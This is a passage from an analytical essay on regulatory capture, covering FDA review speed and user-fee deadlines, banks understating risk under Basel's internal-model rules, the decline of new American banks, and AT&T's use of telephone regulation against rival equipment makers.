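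The familiar company can have an advantage even if its earlier drugs were somewhat more dangerous than average. The agency then starts with a worse opinion of the new drug but is more certain of it. Carpenter proves that this certainty can outweigh the bad reputation, at least for drugs approved early in the review.

Pressure from patients gives the company with the first drug for a disease a separate advantage. Patients press the agency hardest when they have no treatment, and much less once they have a tolerable one. Suppose a disease affects 100,000 people and the first drug helps 60 percent of them. Approving it satisfies 60,000 people. A second drug that also helps 60 percent satisfies only 24,000 of the remaining 40,000, and one that helps 90 percent satisfies only 36,000. If the drugs look equally safe and the agency expects no others soon, it will be in less of a hurry to approve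 the better drug than it was to approve the first.

This result depends on patients not caring much about improvement or price, at least when they lobby the FDA. Carpenter cites AIDS activists, who besieged the agency's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI but chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange to protest the price of AZT, the first AIDS drug. AZT's maker then cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400. The assumption does not hold for very large improvements. If the first drug helps only 10 percent of patients and the agency expects the second to help 90 percent, the second will move through review faster.

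Large companies benefit from all this because they submit more drugs and tend to be the first to develop treatments for new diseases. They can also survive a long review more easily because they have many other products, whereas a delay may bankrupt a company with a single product and impatient investors.

The model and the capture theory make different predictions. If the FDA is learning, a company's size should not affect approval speed once we account for how many drugs it has submitted, whereas if companies are buying influence, their lobbying should affect it. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, examined 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including some the FDA never approved. They attributed up to 70 percent of the large-firm advantage to familiarity and early entry, and found no consistent support for political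 clout as an explanation. At least 30 percent remains unexplained, and lobbying budgets are a crude measure of influence.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, Carpenter and others, 2010) examined 1,080 drugs submitted from 1950 to 2006. Later entrants for a disease had longer reviews, and a one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review. The effect varied much more by disease than by company, which fits pressure from patients better than pressure from producers. It also appears to have grown stronger after 1962.

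These studies make large firms' success under this regulator weaker evidence that they control it, but they give no reason to think that competitors are harmed any less. A company loses as much waiting for a cautious, honest agency as it does waiting for a corrupt one, and a large company that understands this has a motive to welcome licensing even if it doesn't expect to influence the process. Influence can also add to the advantages that large companies have under a neutral agency, since in Carpenter's model a politically powerful company gains more from being early.

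### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it was slow. It had no binding time limits, and a drug could wait years for a decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain among the agency, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire more reviewers and would decide on 90 percent of applications by a deadline. The deadline was 6 months for drugs that promised a significant advance. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997.

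PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, attributes the law to heavy lobbying by the drug industry. The industry did want the law, but so did many patients, especially those with AIDS. Both groups wanted drugs to be available sooner.

The average approval time fell from 34 months to 16 after the law passed, according to PNHP. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Because the money and the deadlines arrived together, we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the faster reviews.

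Drug companies pay much of the direct cost of FDA review through fees. In 2008 these fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. By the early 2020s they paid for roughly two-thirds of the agency's human drug programme. The fee for a full application was more than $4 million in 2025, which is much harder for a new company to afford than a large one. A small business can have the fee waived on its first application.

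### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline may lead reviewers to approve a drug before they have settled their doubts. In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and the Harvard physician Jerry Avorn reported that 14 percent of drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a problem as serious if the drug was withdrawn from the market or given a "black box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks, among the drugs approved close to a deadline.

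The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter conceded that the study had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records were missing "a whole bunch" as well. With corrected data, 15 percent of 88 drugs near the deadline had serious problems, against 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs compared with 11, so moving a few from one group to the other would change the result substantially. The two sides must also have classified drugs differently, because only 28 percent of the drugs in the study count as near the deadline, while Throckmorton put the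 vast majority there.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data and first confirmed that the deadlines changed the agency's behaviour. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance that a drug still under review would be approved was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak, and no similar rise and fall occurred before 1992.

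Carpenter and colleagues then examined 337 drugs from the years when the deadlines applied. For drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for the rest, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The estimates adjust for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. They suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the final stage of the review, when the agency should be working out warnings and plans for managing risks.

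Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to cause problems later, so drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if the deadline did no harm. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the 2012 study omitted obvious factors of this kind and contained several clear errors. After they corrected the data and added controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli is an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so both sides have a stake in the argument.

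Other studies have tested the whole law, not just its deadlines, by comparing drugs from before and after 1992. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, again including Nardinelli, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings. The study that PNHP describes found more warnings and withdrawals after the law. Neither comparison can fully separate riskier approvals from closer monitoring, because an agency that monitors approved drugs more closely will issue more warnings.

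Approvals bunch up sharply before the deadlines, so the deadlines probably did some harm, but the size of the harm is very uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the law may still have been good for patients overall, because people benefit from getting an effective drug a year sooner. If this is capture, it is corrosive capture, in which an industry gets a rule applied less strictly. But the public also had a real interest in faster approval, so it is hard to show that policy moved away from the public interest.

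### What the fees did to entry

Little evidence suggests that the fee law entrenched large companies. Shorter reviews should help small companies most, because delay hurts them most. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues cite a 1999 finding by the economist Mary Olson that the FDA's faster treatment of large firms had disappeared in recent years. A deadline that applies to every company gives the agency less room to review drugs more slowly when they come from companies it doesn't know. However, Zucker found that the 1992 law did not reduce the longer wait for later drugs for the same disease.

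A drug regulator can charge companies fees without committing to review deadlines, and presumably an AI regulator could too. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn believe that fees alone, spent on more scientists, might have sped up drug reviews with fewer safety problems afterwards. Companies would have had less reason to agree to fees without deadlines, since they were paying for a promise of speed.

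Drug companies also get to renegotiate the fees and the FDA's performance goals every five years, because the fee law lapses unless Congress renews it. The current version expires in September 2027, so the FDA and the industry negotiated the next set in 2025 and 2026 for Congress to consider. If Congress didn't renew the law, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. This gives the companies leverage over how the agency works, even if they never ask for a favour on a particular drug.

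## Large banks and international capital rules

Capital requirements make a bank raise part of its funding from shareholders instead of borrowing it. Large American banks came to favour an international capital standard in the 1980s because it would also bind their Japanese competitors. Since 2004, international rules have let the largest banks estimate the risks that determine how much capital they must have. Drug companies have less control over their own regulation, because the FDA judges the results of the trials they run on their products.

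### How a capital requirement works

A bank funds its loans mainly with deposits and other debt, which it must repay in full. The rest is capital, which comes from shareholders and from profits the bank has kept, and shareholders take the first losses.

The table compares two invented banks that each have $100 million of loans. Both pay 5 percent interest on deposits, and the second bank has $4 million more in deposits, so it makes $200,000 less profit.

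| | Bank with more capital | Bank with less capital |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | $92 million | $96 million |
| Capital | $8 million | $4 million |
| Profit in a normal year | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Return on capital | 12.5% | 20% |
| Capital left after losing $5 million on loans | $3 million | none (the bank fails) |

The second bank's shareholders do much better in a normal year, but in a bad year their bank fails, and the last $1 million of the loss falls on depositors or on the government fund that insures them. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that safety nets such as deposit insurance prevent needless runs on banks but also encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for society. A capital requirement counteracts this by making shareholders risk more of their own money.

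### Why American banks wanted Japanese banks to have the same rule

In August 1982 Mexico announced it could no longer pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent more than their entire capital to these countries. When the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the same countries, many people saw the request as a bailout of the banks. Congress approved the money in 1983 but attached a law requiring regulators to set minimum capital levels.

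The large banks now faced stricter rules at home and complained that their foreign competitors did not. Japanese banks, which held much less capital, captured over a third of international lending during the 1980s.

Suppose that shareholders expect 15 percent a year and depositors 5 percent. Funding a $100 million loan then costs $5.6 million a year for a bank with 6 percent capital and $5.3 million for a bank with 3 percent, so the second bank can charge the borrower $300,000 a year less. The real gap would be smaller, because shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank. An American bank that already had to comply would lose nothing if its Japanese competitors had to comply too. Requiring them to comply is a mild version of raising rivals' costs, since it only brings their costs up to the American bank's own.

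American regulators took the idea to the Basel Committee, a group that meets in Switzerland and is made up of bank supervisors from the main financial countries. The talks moved slowly until January 1987, when the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. Foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London had reason to fear they would have to meet it. Japan and the other members accepted a common standard by the end of the year, and the committee published the final Basel Accord in July 1988.

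The accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their "risk-weighted" assets. Most rich countries' government debt had a weight of zero, home mortgages 50 percent and ordinary company loans 100 percent. A bank with $20 million of such government debt, $40 million of mortgages and $40 million of company loans therefore had $60 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $4.8 million of capital.

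### Safety or redistribution

The accord's two stated aims were to strengthen the international banking system and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks", as quoted in a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, explain the accord mainly by American domestic politics. In their model, politicians sometimes propose international institutions to resolve a dilemma at home, and may intend those institutions to take wealth from foreigners. Congress wanted to restrain the banks without driving their business abroad. An international standard let it do both, partly at the expense of Japanese banks. Oatley and Nabors stress that other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping their existing rules. If every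 country had expected to gain, this pressure should have been unnecessary.

The rival reading is that the accord fixed a safety problem the countries shared. A large bank's failure could spread abroad, so every country stood to gain from safer banks everywhere. But each feared that strict rules at home would only move lending to banks in laxer countries. The two companies in Laufer and colleagues' model face a similar problem.

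American pressure is weaker evidence for redistribution than it first appears, because a country whose banks win business through lax rules will resist a common standard even if it makes the whole system safer. The timing of the American campaign is better evidence, since it followed a law that had put American banks at a disadvantage. However, several of the largest American banks also had to strengthen their own capital to meet the accord, so it did not simply favor them.

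Both readings can be true. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the banks' motive does not make the accord a case of capture, because their lobbying helped spread a requirement for more capital, which the public needed banks to hold.

The accord's effect is harder to judge. Large banks' capital ratios rose in the following years, but investors and national regulators were already demanding higher ratios after the debt crisis. Japan also won the right for its banks to count part of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, which made the rule much easier to meet while Tokyo's stock market was rising. The Cato paper reports that the accord was widely criticised for failing to achieve its aims.

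### Letting banks measure their own risk

Under the 1988 weights, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a risky one, so it could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to the risky one. Large banks argued that their own models measured risk better than the weights did.

Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, allowed banks to use those models. A bank with approved models estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. The formula calculates what share of such loans would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. It multiplies this by the share of each defaulted loan that the bank would lose, then subtracts the losses expected in an average year, which the bank should cover from its income.

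The table applies the formula to a $100 million corporate loan, using the standard assumptions that the loan runs for two and a half years and that the bank would lose 45 percent of it in a default. With a fixed weight of 100 percent, the bank would always need $8 million of capital for the loan.

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20% | $1.6 million |
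| 0.10% | 30% | $2.4 million |
| 0.50% | 70% | $5.6 million |
| 1.00% | 92% | $7.4 million |
| 5.00% | 150% | $12.0 million |

If a bank lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it needs about a quarter less capital for the same loan. Lowering the estimate from 0.10 to 0.05 percent reduces the capital needed by about a third. The second change is also very hard for a supervisor to challenge. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the supervisor would expect one default a year under the higher estimate and one every two years under the lower, so it would take many years of data to tell which was right.

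The models were expensive. A German bank had to show that it had used each model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters, all of which needed regular checking. To compensate banks for the expense, regulators set the formula so that those using models would need slightly less capital on average. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 applied to use models, but those 45 made about half of the loans in the data.

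The United States required the largest international banks, those with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, to use the models, according to Plosser and Santos (2014) in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. Other banks could opt in.

### German banks and the same borrower

Behn and colleagues could test the models because German banks adopted them gradually. Supervisors approved the models for one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements depended on its models for some loans and on fixed risk weights for others. The bank reported default estimates for both kinds of loan.

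Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, so both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the same year. Sometimes one bank's estimate affected its required capital and the other's did not. If the models were unbiased, the two estimates should have been about equal. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

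The lower estimates were also wrong. From 2008 to 2012, loans under the models had an average estimated default rate of 1.8 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the same banks' other loans, but they defaulted more often every year. If the banks had used actual default rates in the formula, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more than the rules required for these loans.

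The recession of 2009 does not seem to explain the low default estimates. Models built on good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones, but the same banks' estimates for their other loans were accurate or slightly too high during the same period. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the models, 8.8 percent on average against 7.9 percent for the others, which suggests they knew these loans were no safer.

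Another possibility is that supervisors happened to approve the worst models first. In fact they approved the models with the best data first, and these were better at ranking borrowers from safe to risky. The ranking was good, but the overall level was too low. The bias was also largest where it paid most:

- for safe borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital
- at banks with little capital to spare
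- under an advanced version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the formula's inputs

Banks underestimated defaults by about a percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. They did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse them of fraud. The bias in new loans is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

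The large banks used the capital they saved to grow. Those with models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the smaller banks that kept fixed weights. Some of this growth may have been useful, since Basel II was supposed to make lending to safe companies cheaper, and Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the weaker protection from losses. But the growth shifted business towards the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

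### American banks and the same loan

Several banks often share one large loan, and American regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan. Their data covered 14,870 shared loans and credit lines from 2010 to 2013, with estimates from 15 very large banks.

One bank's risk estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point less in their main capital ratio. That is a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7 percent. For a loan with average terms in the data, reducing the estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 percent lowers the risk weight from 90 to 75 percent, so the bank needs a sixth less capital.

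The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it less likely that banks with less capital were just more optimistic or more willing to take risks. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up a larger part of the bank's portfolio. The risks that low-capital banks reported also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that they set prices using information they had left out of their reports.

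The American study compares banks only with each other, so unlike the German one, it cannot show that estimates were too low overall. Some of its banks were still in a trial period, when the models did not yet determine their capital. These banks had a reason to settle on favourable models before the trial ended, but they gained little from them immediately. Together, the two studies are strong evidence because each makes up for a weakness in the other.

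The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) describes similar research on large banks' trading. Those banks also underreported risk when doing so saved capital, especially when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate numbers.

The headline requirement stayed at 8 percent throughout. The largest banks gained because they controlled the number that the 8 percent applied to, and because small banks could not afford the models needed to do the same. On paper, the rule was long, technical and apparently strict. Even supervisors who work full-time inside a large bank would struggle to check thousands of parameters, and a regulator that relied on AI companies' own measures of capability might have the same difficulty.

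This is closest to what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since even a diluted capital requirement was better than none. But the evidence of intent is indirect, because it comes from patterns in the estimates, not from anything the banks wrote or said.

### A limit on what models can save

By 2014 some regulators no longer trusted banks' internal risk models. Daniel Tarullo, then the US Federal Reserve governor responsible for bank regulation, warned of "manifold risks of gaming, mistake, and monitoring difficulty". Santos quotes the warning in slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*.

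In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a floor of 72.5 percent: a bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models may not fall below that share of what the standard weights would give. If a bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion under the standard weights and $60 billion under its models, an 8 percent requirement would mean $8 billion of capital under the standard weights and $4.8 billion under the models. The floor raises the requirement under the models to $5.8 billion.

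The floor limits how much banks can gain from low estimates, but they still have an incentive to make them. A bank whose models produce a figure of $80 billion can still reduce its required capital by lowering that figure to $72.5 billion. The European Union is introducing the floor in steps, from 50 percent in 2025 to the full 72.5 percent in 2030.

The United States already has a stricter arrangement. Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* explains that large American banks calculate their capital by two methods and must meet the higher result, so using favourable models cannot reduce their requirement below the standard calculation. In March 2026 the federal regulators proposed to replace this with a single calculation. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the new calculation would use standardised methods and end the approaches that rely on banks' own models for the largest banks, generally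 those with at least $700 billion in assets. Banks could still use models for some trading risks, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the 72.5 percent floor would not apply to these.

Although the models would be taken away, the whole package would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by 2.4 percent, according to Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026). The package replaces a 2023 proposal that the industry had widely opposed. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder reports in *Bowman* (2026).

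### The disappearance of new banks

The German study shows that large banks grew faster than small ones, but it has no data on new banks. Evidence on entry usually comes from the United States, where governments tightened many banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2015 Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, told investors that regulation and technology had raised barriers to entry higher than at any other time in modern history. Critics often cite the remark as an admission that the new rules protect large banks.

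Entry into American banking collapsed after 2009. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) counts an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, and four in total from 2010 to 2015. But interest rates also fell almost to zero in the later period, and demand for loans was weak. Low rates hurt new banks in particular because they have no older loans at higher rates.

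To separate these causes, Adams and Gramlich modelled the number of new banks in each county using interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. They added a variable for the years from 2010 onward to capture everything else that changed after the crisis, including regulation. They could then vary economic conditions and the post-2010 effect separately in the model.

| Conditions in the model | Predicted new banks a year |
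|---|---|
| Economy of 2006, without the post-2010 effect | 136 |
| Economy of 2013, without the post-2010 effect | 34 |
| Economy of 2006, with the post-2010 effect | 9 |

Low interest rates and weak demand alone would therefore have caused a fall of 75 percent, and the post-2010 effect alone a fall of 94 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because many people who might have started a bank had more than one sufficient reason not to.

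Regulation may not account for the whole 94 percent, because the variable also captures fear after the crisis and any unusual effect of near-zero interest rates. Adams and Gramlich conclude that the effect of regulation could be anywhere from nothing to almost the entire decline. They found some signs of other causes. For instance, existing banks also stopped expanding into new areas, which a rule that applied only to new banks would not explain.

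If low interest rates were the main obstacle, new banks should have returned when rates rose. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5 percent in 2023, but only nine new banks opened that year. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, report an average of fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Something more lasting than the weak economy must have kept new banks away.

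Jones and colleagues think it was mainly technology. Online banking lets a large bank serve a distant town without opening a branch there, and it spreads the cost of software over many more customers. In their model of the years 1960 to 2023, a typical increase in business spending on information technology reduces the number of new banks by 88 a year under average conditions. A similar increase in the capital that founders must raise reduces it by 57, and one in the volume of federal regulation by 34. (A typical increase here means one standard deviation.)

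These estimates are rough. The model measures regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers the whole economy, and a page count doesn't show what the rules require. Spending on technology has also risen fairly steadily for decades, so its estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that rose at the same time, including the complexity of banking law. Still, the result makes it unlikely that regulation alone explains the collapse, and Blankfein had named technology too.

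Blankfein's remark is also about a different market. A new bank in a small town does not compete with Goldman Sachs for large corporate clients, so the number of new banks does not measure how well regulation protects the largest ones from serious rivals. Some post-2008 rules, such as extra capital requirements, apply only to the biggest banks and probably help their smaller competitors.

Rules aimed directly at new banks are more clearly connected to entry. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, extended how long a new bank must keep to its approved business plan from three years to seven. It restored the three-year period in 2016, and new banks remained rare. Founders must also raise their opening capital before they have any customers. When Adams and Gramlich wrote, this was about $3 million in Georgia and could be more than $30 million in New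 York City.

Relaxing such rules now would probably lead to only a few more new banks. Jones and colleagues use a model to predict 16 new banks a year under 2023 conditions, and at most 13 more with large cuts in both regulation and opening capital. They warn that lower opening capital would also make new banks more likely to fail in their early years.

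## AT&T, telephone regulation and equipment said to endanger the network

For most of the twentieth century AT&T and its local subsidiaries, the Bell System, ran the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly. AT&T had asked for the regulation. The company forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to their telephones, arguing that faulty equipment could injure workers or disrupt other people's calls. The danger was real, but a published technical standard that any manufacturer could meet was enough to address it, and the standard opened the equipment market that AT&T's ban had kept closed to other companies.

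### Why Vail asked for public control

Theodore Vail returned to AT&T as president in April 1907. The original telephone patents had expired in the 1890s, and independent companies had since opened many exchanges, often in the same towns as Bell's. Rival exchanges did not connect with each other, so a shop that wanted to reach every customer had to pay for two telephones.

In AT&T's annual reports, Vail argued that this competition was wasteful. An exchange becomes more useful to each subscriber as it reaches more people, and two exchanges need two sets of poles, wires and operators. In the report for 1907, he accepted that a company without competitors should face public control, provided the control was "independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just" and allowed a fair return on capital.

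Vail was more explicit about the bargain in the report for 1910. He wrote that regulation by permanent commissions had "come to stay", and that it should give the public good service at fair rates. In exchange, "there should also be state protection" from competitors that served only the profitable customers. AT&T ran lines to places that would never pay for themselves, and a competitor could undercut it by leaving those places out. "Effective, aggressive competition, and regulation and control are inconsistent with each other", Vail wrote, in a line quoted by Mises Wire, a free-market publication that regards his return as the beginning of the end of telephone competition.

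Regulation also offered AT&T protection from state ownership. Governments ran the telephones in most other countries, and Vail predicted that under wise regulation "state ownership is doomed". Olney had made a similar argument to the railroads about their commission. Vail wanted the commissions to stay out of management, but he trusted them more than legislatures, which he thought acted for political advantage.

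Vail had figures to support his claim that competition did not help customers. Between 1895 and 1909, Bell's yearly revenue from local service fell from about $70 to $31 per telephone, by almost the same percentage in cities with a competitor as in cities without one. In 1909, Bell's lowest home rate averaged $22.80 in cities with competition and $23.75 in the others. Its lowest business rate averaged $41.25 with competition and $36.00 without.

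These figures are weaker evidence than they look. An independent company could start up in almost any city, so Bell had a reason to cut its rates even where it had no competitor yet. By Vail's own count, the cities with competition had about 7 percent more telephones per person, even though those cities were smaller.

AT&T also caused some of the waste. Subscribers needed two telephones because Bell refused to connect its exchanges with a competitor's in the same town. Vail replied that connecting them would leave the duplicate poles and wires in place. He also argued that a call needs an unbroken circuit under one company's control, so operators from rival companies with different equipment would give bad service. He called forced connection "confiscation". AT&T later made much the same argument about controlling the whole circuit when customers wanted to attach their own equipment.

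Bell was less strict with companies that did not compete with it. A policy that Vail printed in the report for 1911 let them connect to Bell's long-distance lines with any make of equipment that gave "commercial service". So, at least on paper, AT&T could work with a performance standard when it had no competitor to exclude.

### What AT&T obtained

The state commissions largely sided with Vail. By the end of 1911, 28 states had commissions with power over telephones. New Jersey's commission declared that one company in an area was preferable to two, and Ohio and Michigan had passed laws that let competing telephone companies merge.

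The federal government was less friendly, because AT&T was buying independent telephone companies and had acquired a large stake in Western Union, the telegraph company. AT&T faced an antitrust case, and in December 1913 one of its vice presidents, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general. He offered to sell AT&T's Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies without official approval, and let the independents use AT&T's long-distance lines.

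The Kingsbury Commitment did not require rival exchanges in the same town to connect. AT&T could still swap territory with independents, which left each company with a local monopoly. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, and AT&T went back to buying them. By 1934 it owned about 80 percent of American telephones and the only national long-distance network.

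The industry's intent is unusually clear here because Vail asked for protection in print. It is less clear whether that protection hurt the public. One network is more useful than two that do not connect, and AT&T extended its own to unprofitable places. But a law requiring competing exchanges to connect might have given subscribers a single network while preserving competition.

AT&T's support for regulation had limits, as the drug makers' did. When Congress was writing the 1934 law that created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), AT&T lobbied against proposed provisions on rates and competition. Its president, Walter Gifford, warned a leading senator that such measures would wreck the telephone business.

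### The Hush-A-Phone

A telephone company sets out its prices and conditions in a "tariff", which it writes itself and files with the regulator. AT&T's tariffs barred customers from attaching anything that the telephone company had not supplied. If a customer did so anyway, the company could remove the device or cut off the customer's service.

Since 1921 the Hush-A-Phone Corporation had sold a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 went into use. The telephone companies told shops and customers that the tariff prohibited it. Hush-A-Phone complained to the FCC in December 1948, and the FCC took seven years to reject the complaint.

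The FCC accepted that the cup did no physical damage. The telephone companies had argued that people would leave the receiver off the hook because the cup was so clumsy, but the FCC found this "largely conjectural". The FCC relied instead on a loss of clarity. When a speaker pressed the cup against the face for privacy, the voice at the other end lost up to 13 decibels, which leaves about a twentieth of the sound's power.

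The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FCC's order in November 1956 (*Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, 1956). The muffled sound affected only the two people on the call, and the telephone companies agreed that a customer could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice at least as much. The judges held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

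The D.C. Circuit raised a further problem in a footnote, without deciding it. AT&T could keep supplying its own switches for reducing noise on the line until the FCC told it to stop, but Hush-A-Phone could not sell its product until the FCC gave permission. The FCC then took more than four years after the final arguments to decide the case. The judges thought this "inherently unfair". As with slow drug reviews, delay helped the established company whether or not the regulator meant it to.

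*The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) calls 1956 an important turning point in the history of telecommunications, but that year's ruling changed little at first. The FCC ordered AT&T to permit any device that did not injure its workers, its equipment or its service to the public. AT&T's 1957 tariff still prohibited devices that linked a telephone to another communications system, and the FCC let it take effect.

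### The Carterfone

Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling such a device in 1959. The Carterfone let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio, such as a driver in a truck. An operator at the radio's base station placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device passed sound between the telephone and the radio, switching on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. No wire joined the two systems. Carter sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966, although the telephone companies warned customers that they could lose their service for using it.

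Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the question of the tariff to the FCC. An oil industry committee and a retailers' research institute sided with Carter. The association of independent telephone companies sided with AT&T, presumably because its members had the same monopoly over equipment in their own territories.

AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. It said that attaching other firms' equipment would divide responsibility for making each part work, and that suppliers would resist any network improvement that made their equipment obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but still thought a general ban on outside equipment wise, because of the risk to "the heart of the nation's communications network".

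The commissioners rejected the general ban as well. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC ruled that the tariff had been unlawful from the start because it prohibited "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T could still exclude devices that caused harm and set reasonable technical standards. It could revise those standards if it improved the network, and owners of old devices would then have to rebuild them or stop using them.

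The Supreme Court of California read the decision to mean that a telephone company can exclude a device only if it shows that the device has caused harm or probably will, not just that it might. Under the old tariff, newcomers had to prove their devices safe and often waited years for an answer.

### A protective device that only AT&T supplied

AT&T had prepared for this. In 1967 its chairman, H. I. Romnes, said that customers might attach their own equipment if "suitable interfaces or buffer devices" protected other users. AT&T's replacement tariffs took effect in January 1969, and the FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) describes them in detail.

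Customers could now wire another company's equipment to the line, but only through a "connecting arrangement" that the telephone company supplied. The equipment also had to stay within the tariff's technical limits. Customers could avoid the connecting arrangement by passing sound through the handset, as the Carterfone did.

The telephone company also kept control of "network control signaling", the dialling and other signals that operate exchanges and record charges. Because an ordinary telephone dials, customers could not replace AT&T's telephone with another make. The tariff made limited exceptions for railroads, power and pipeline companies, NASA and the armed forces. Evidently, organisations other than AT&T could signal safely with their own equipment, although they had engineers and most households did not.

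The connecting arrangement made competitors' newly legal machines more expensive to use, a good example of raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rival manufacturer sells an answering machine for $200 and AT&T charges $3 a month for the connecting arrangement (both prices are invented). Over five years, the customer pays AT&T, the manufacturer's largest competitor, an extra $180, which nearly doubles the cost of the machine. A customer who rents AT&T's own machine doesn't pay this charge.

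The FCC let the tariffs take effect without approving them. It said the Carterfone ruling covered additions to the telephone system but not replacements for parts of it, and it ordered a series of technical conferences. Nicholas Johnson, the commissioner who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electric company that insisted on a monopoly on toasters, and warned that reformers often lose in "the dark backrooms of practical implementation" what they have won in public.

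### Which hazards were real

The FCC also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a technical assessment. The panel included a vice president of Bell Laboratories and an assistant vice president of AT&T, along with people from Xerox, computer companies and research institutes. Its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled attachment would be harmful and that AT&T's technical limits had a sound basis.

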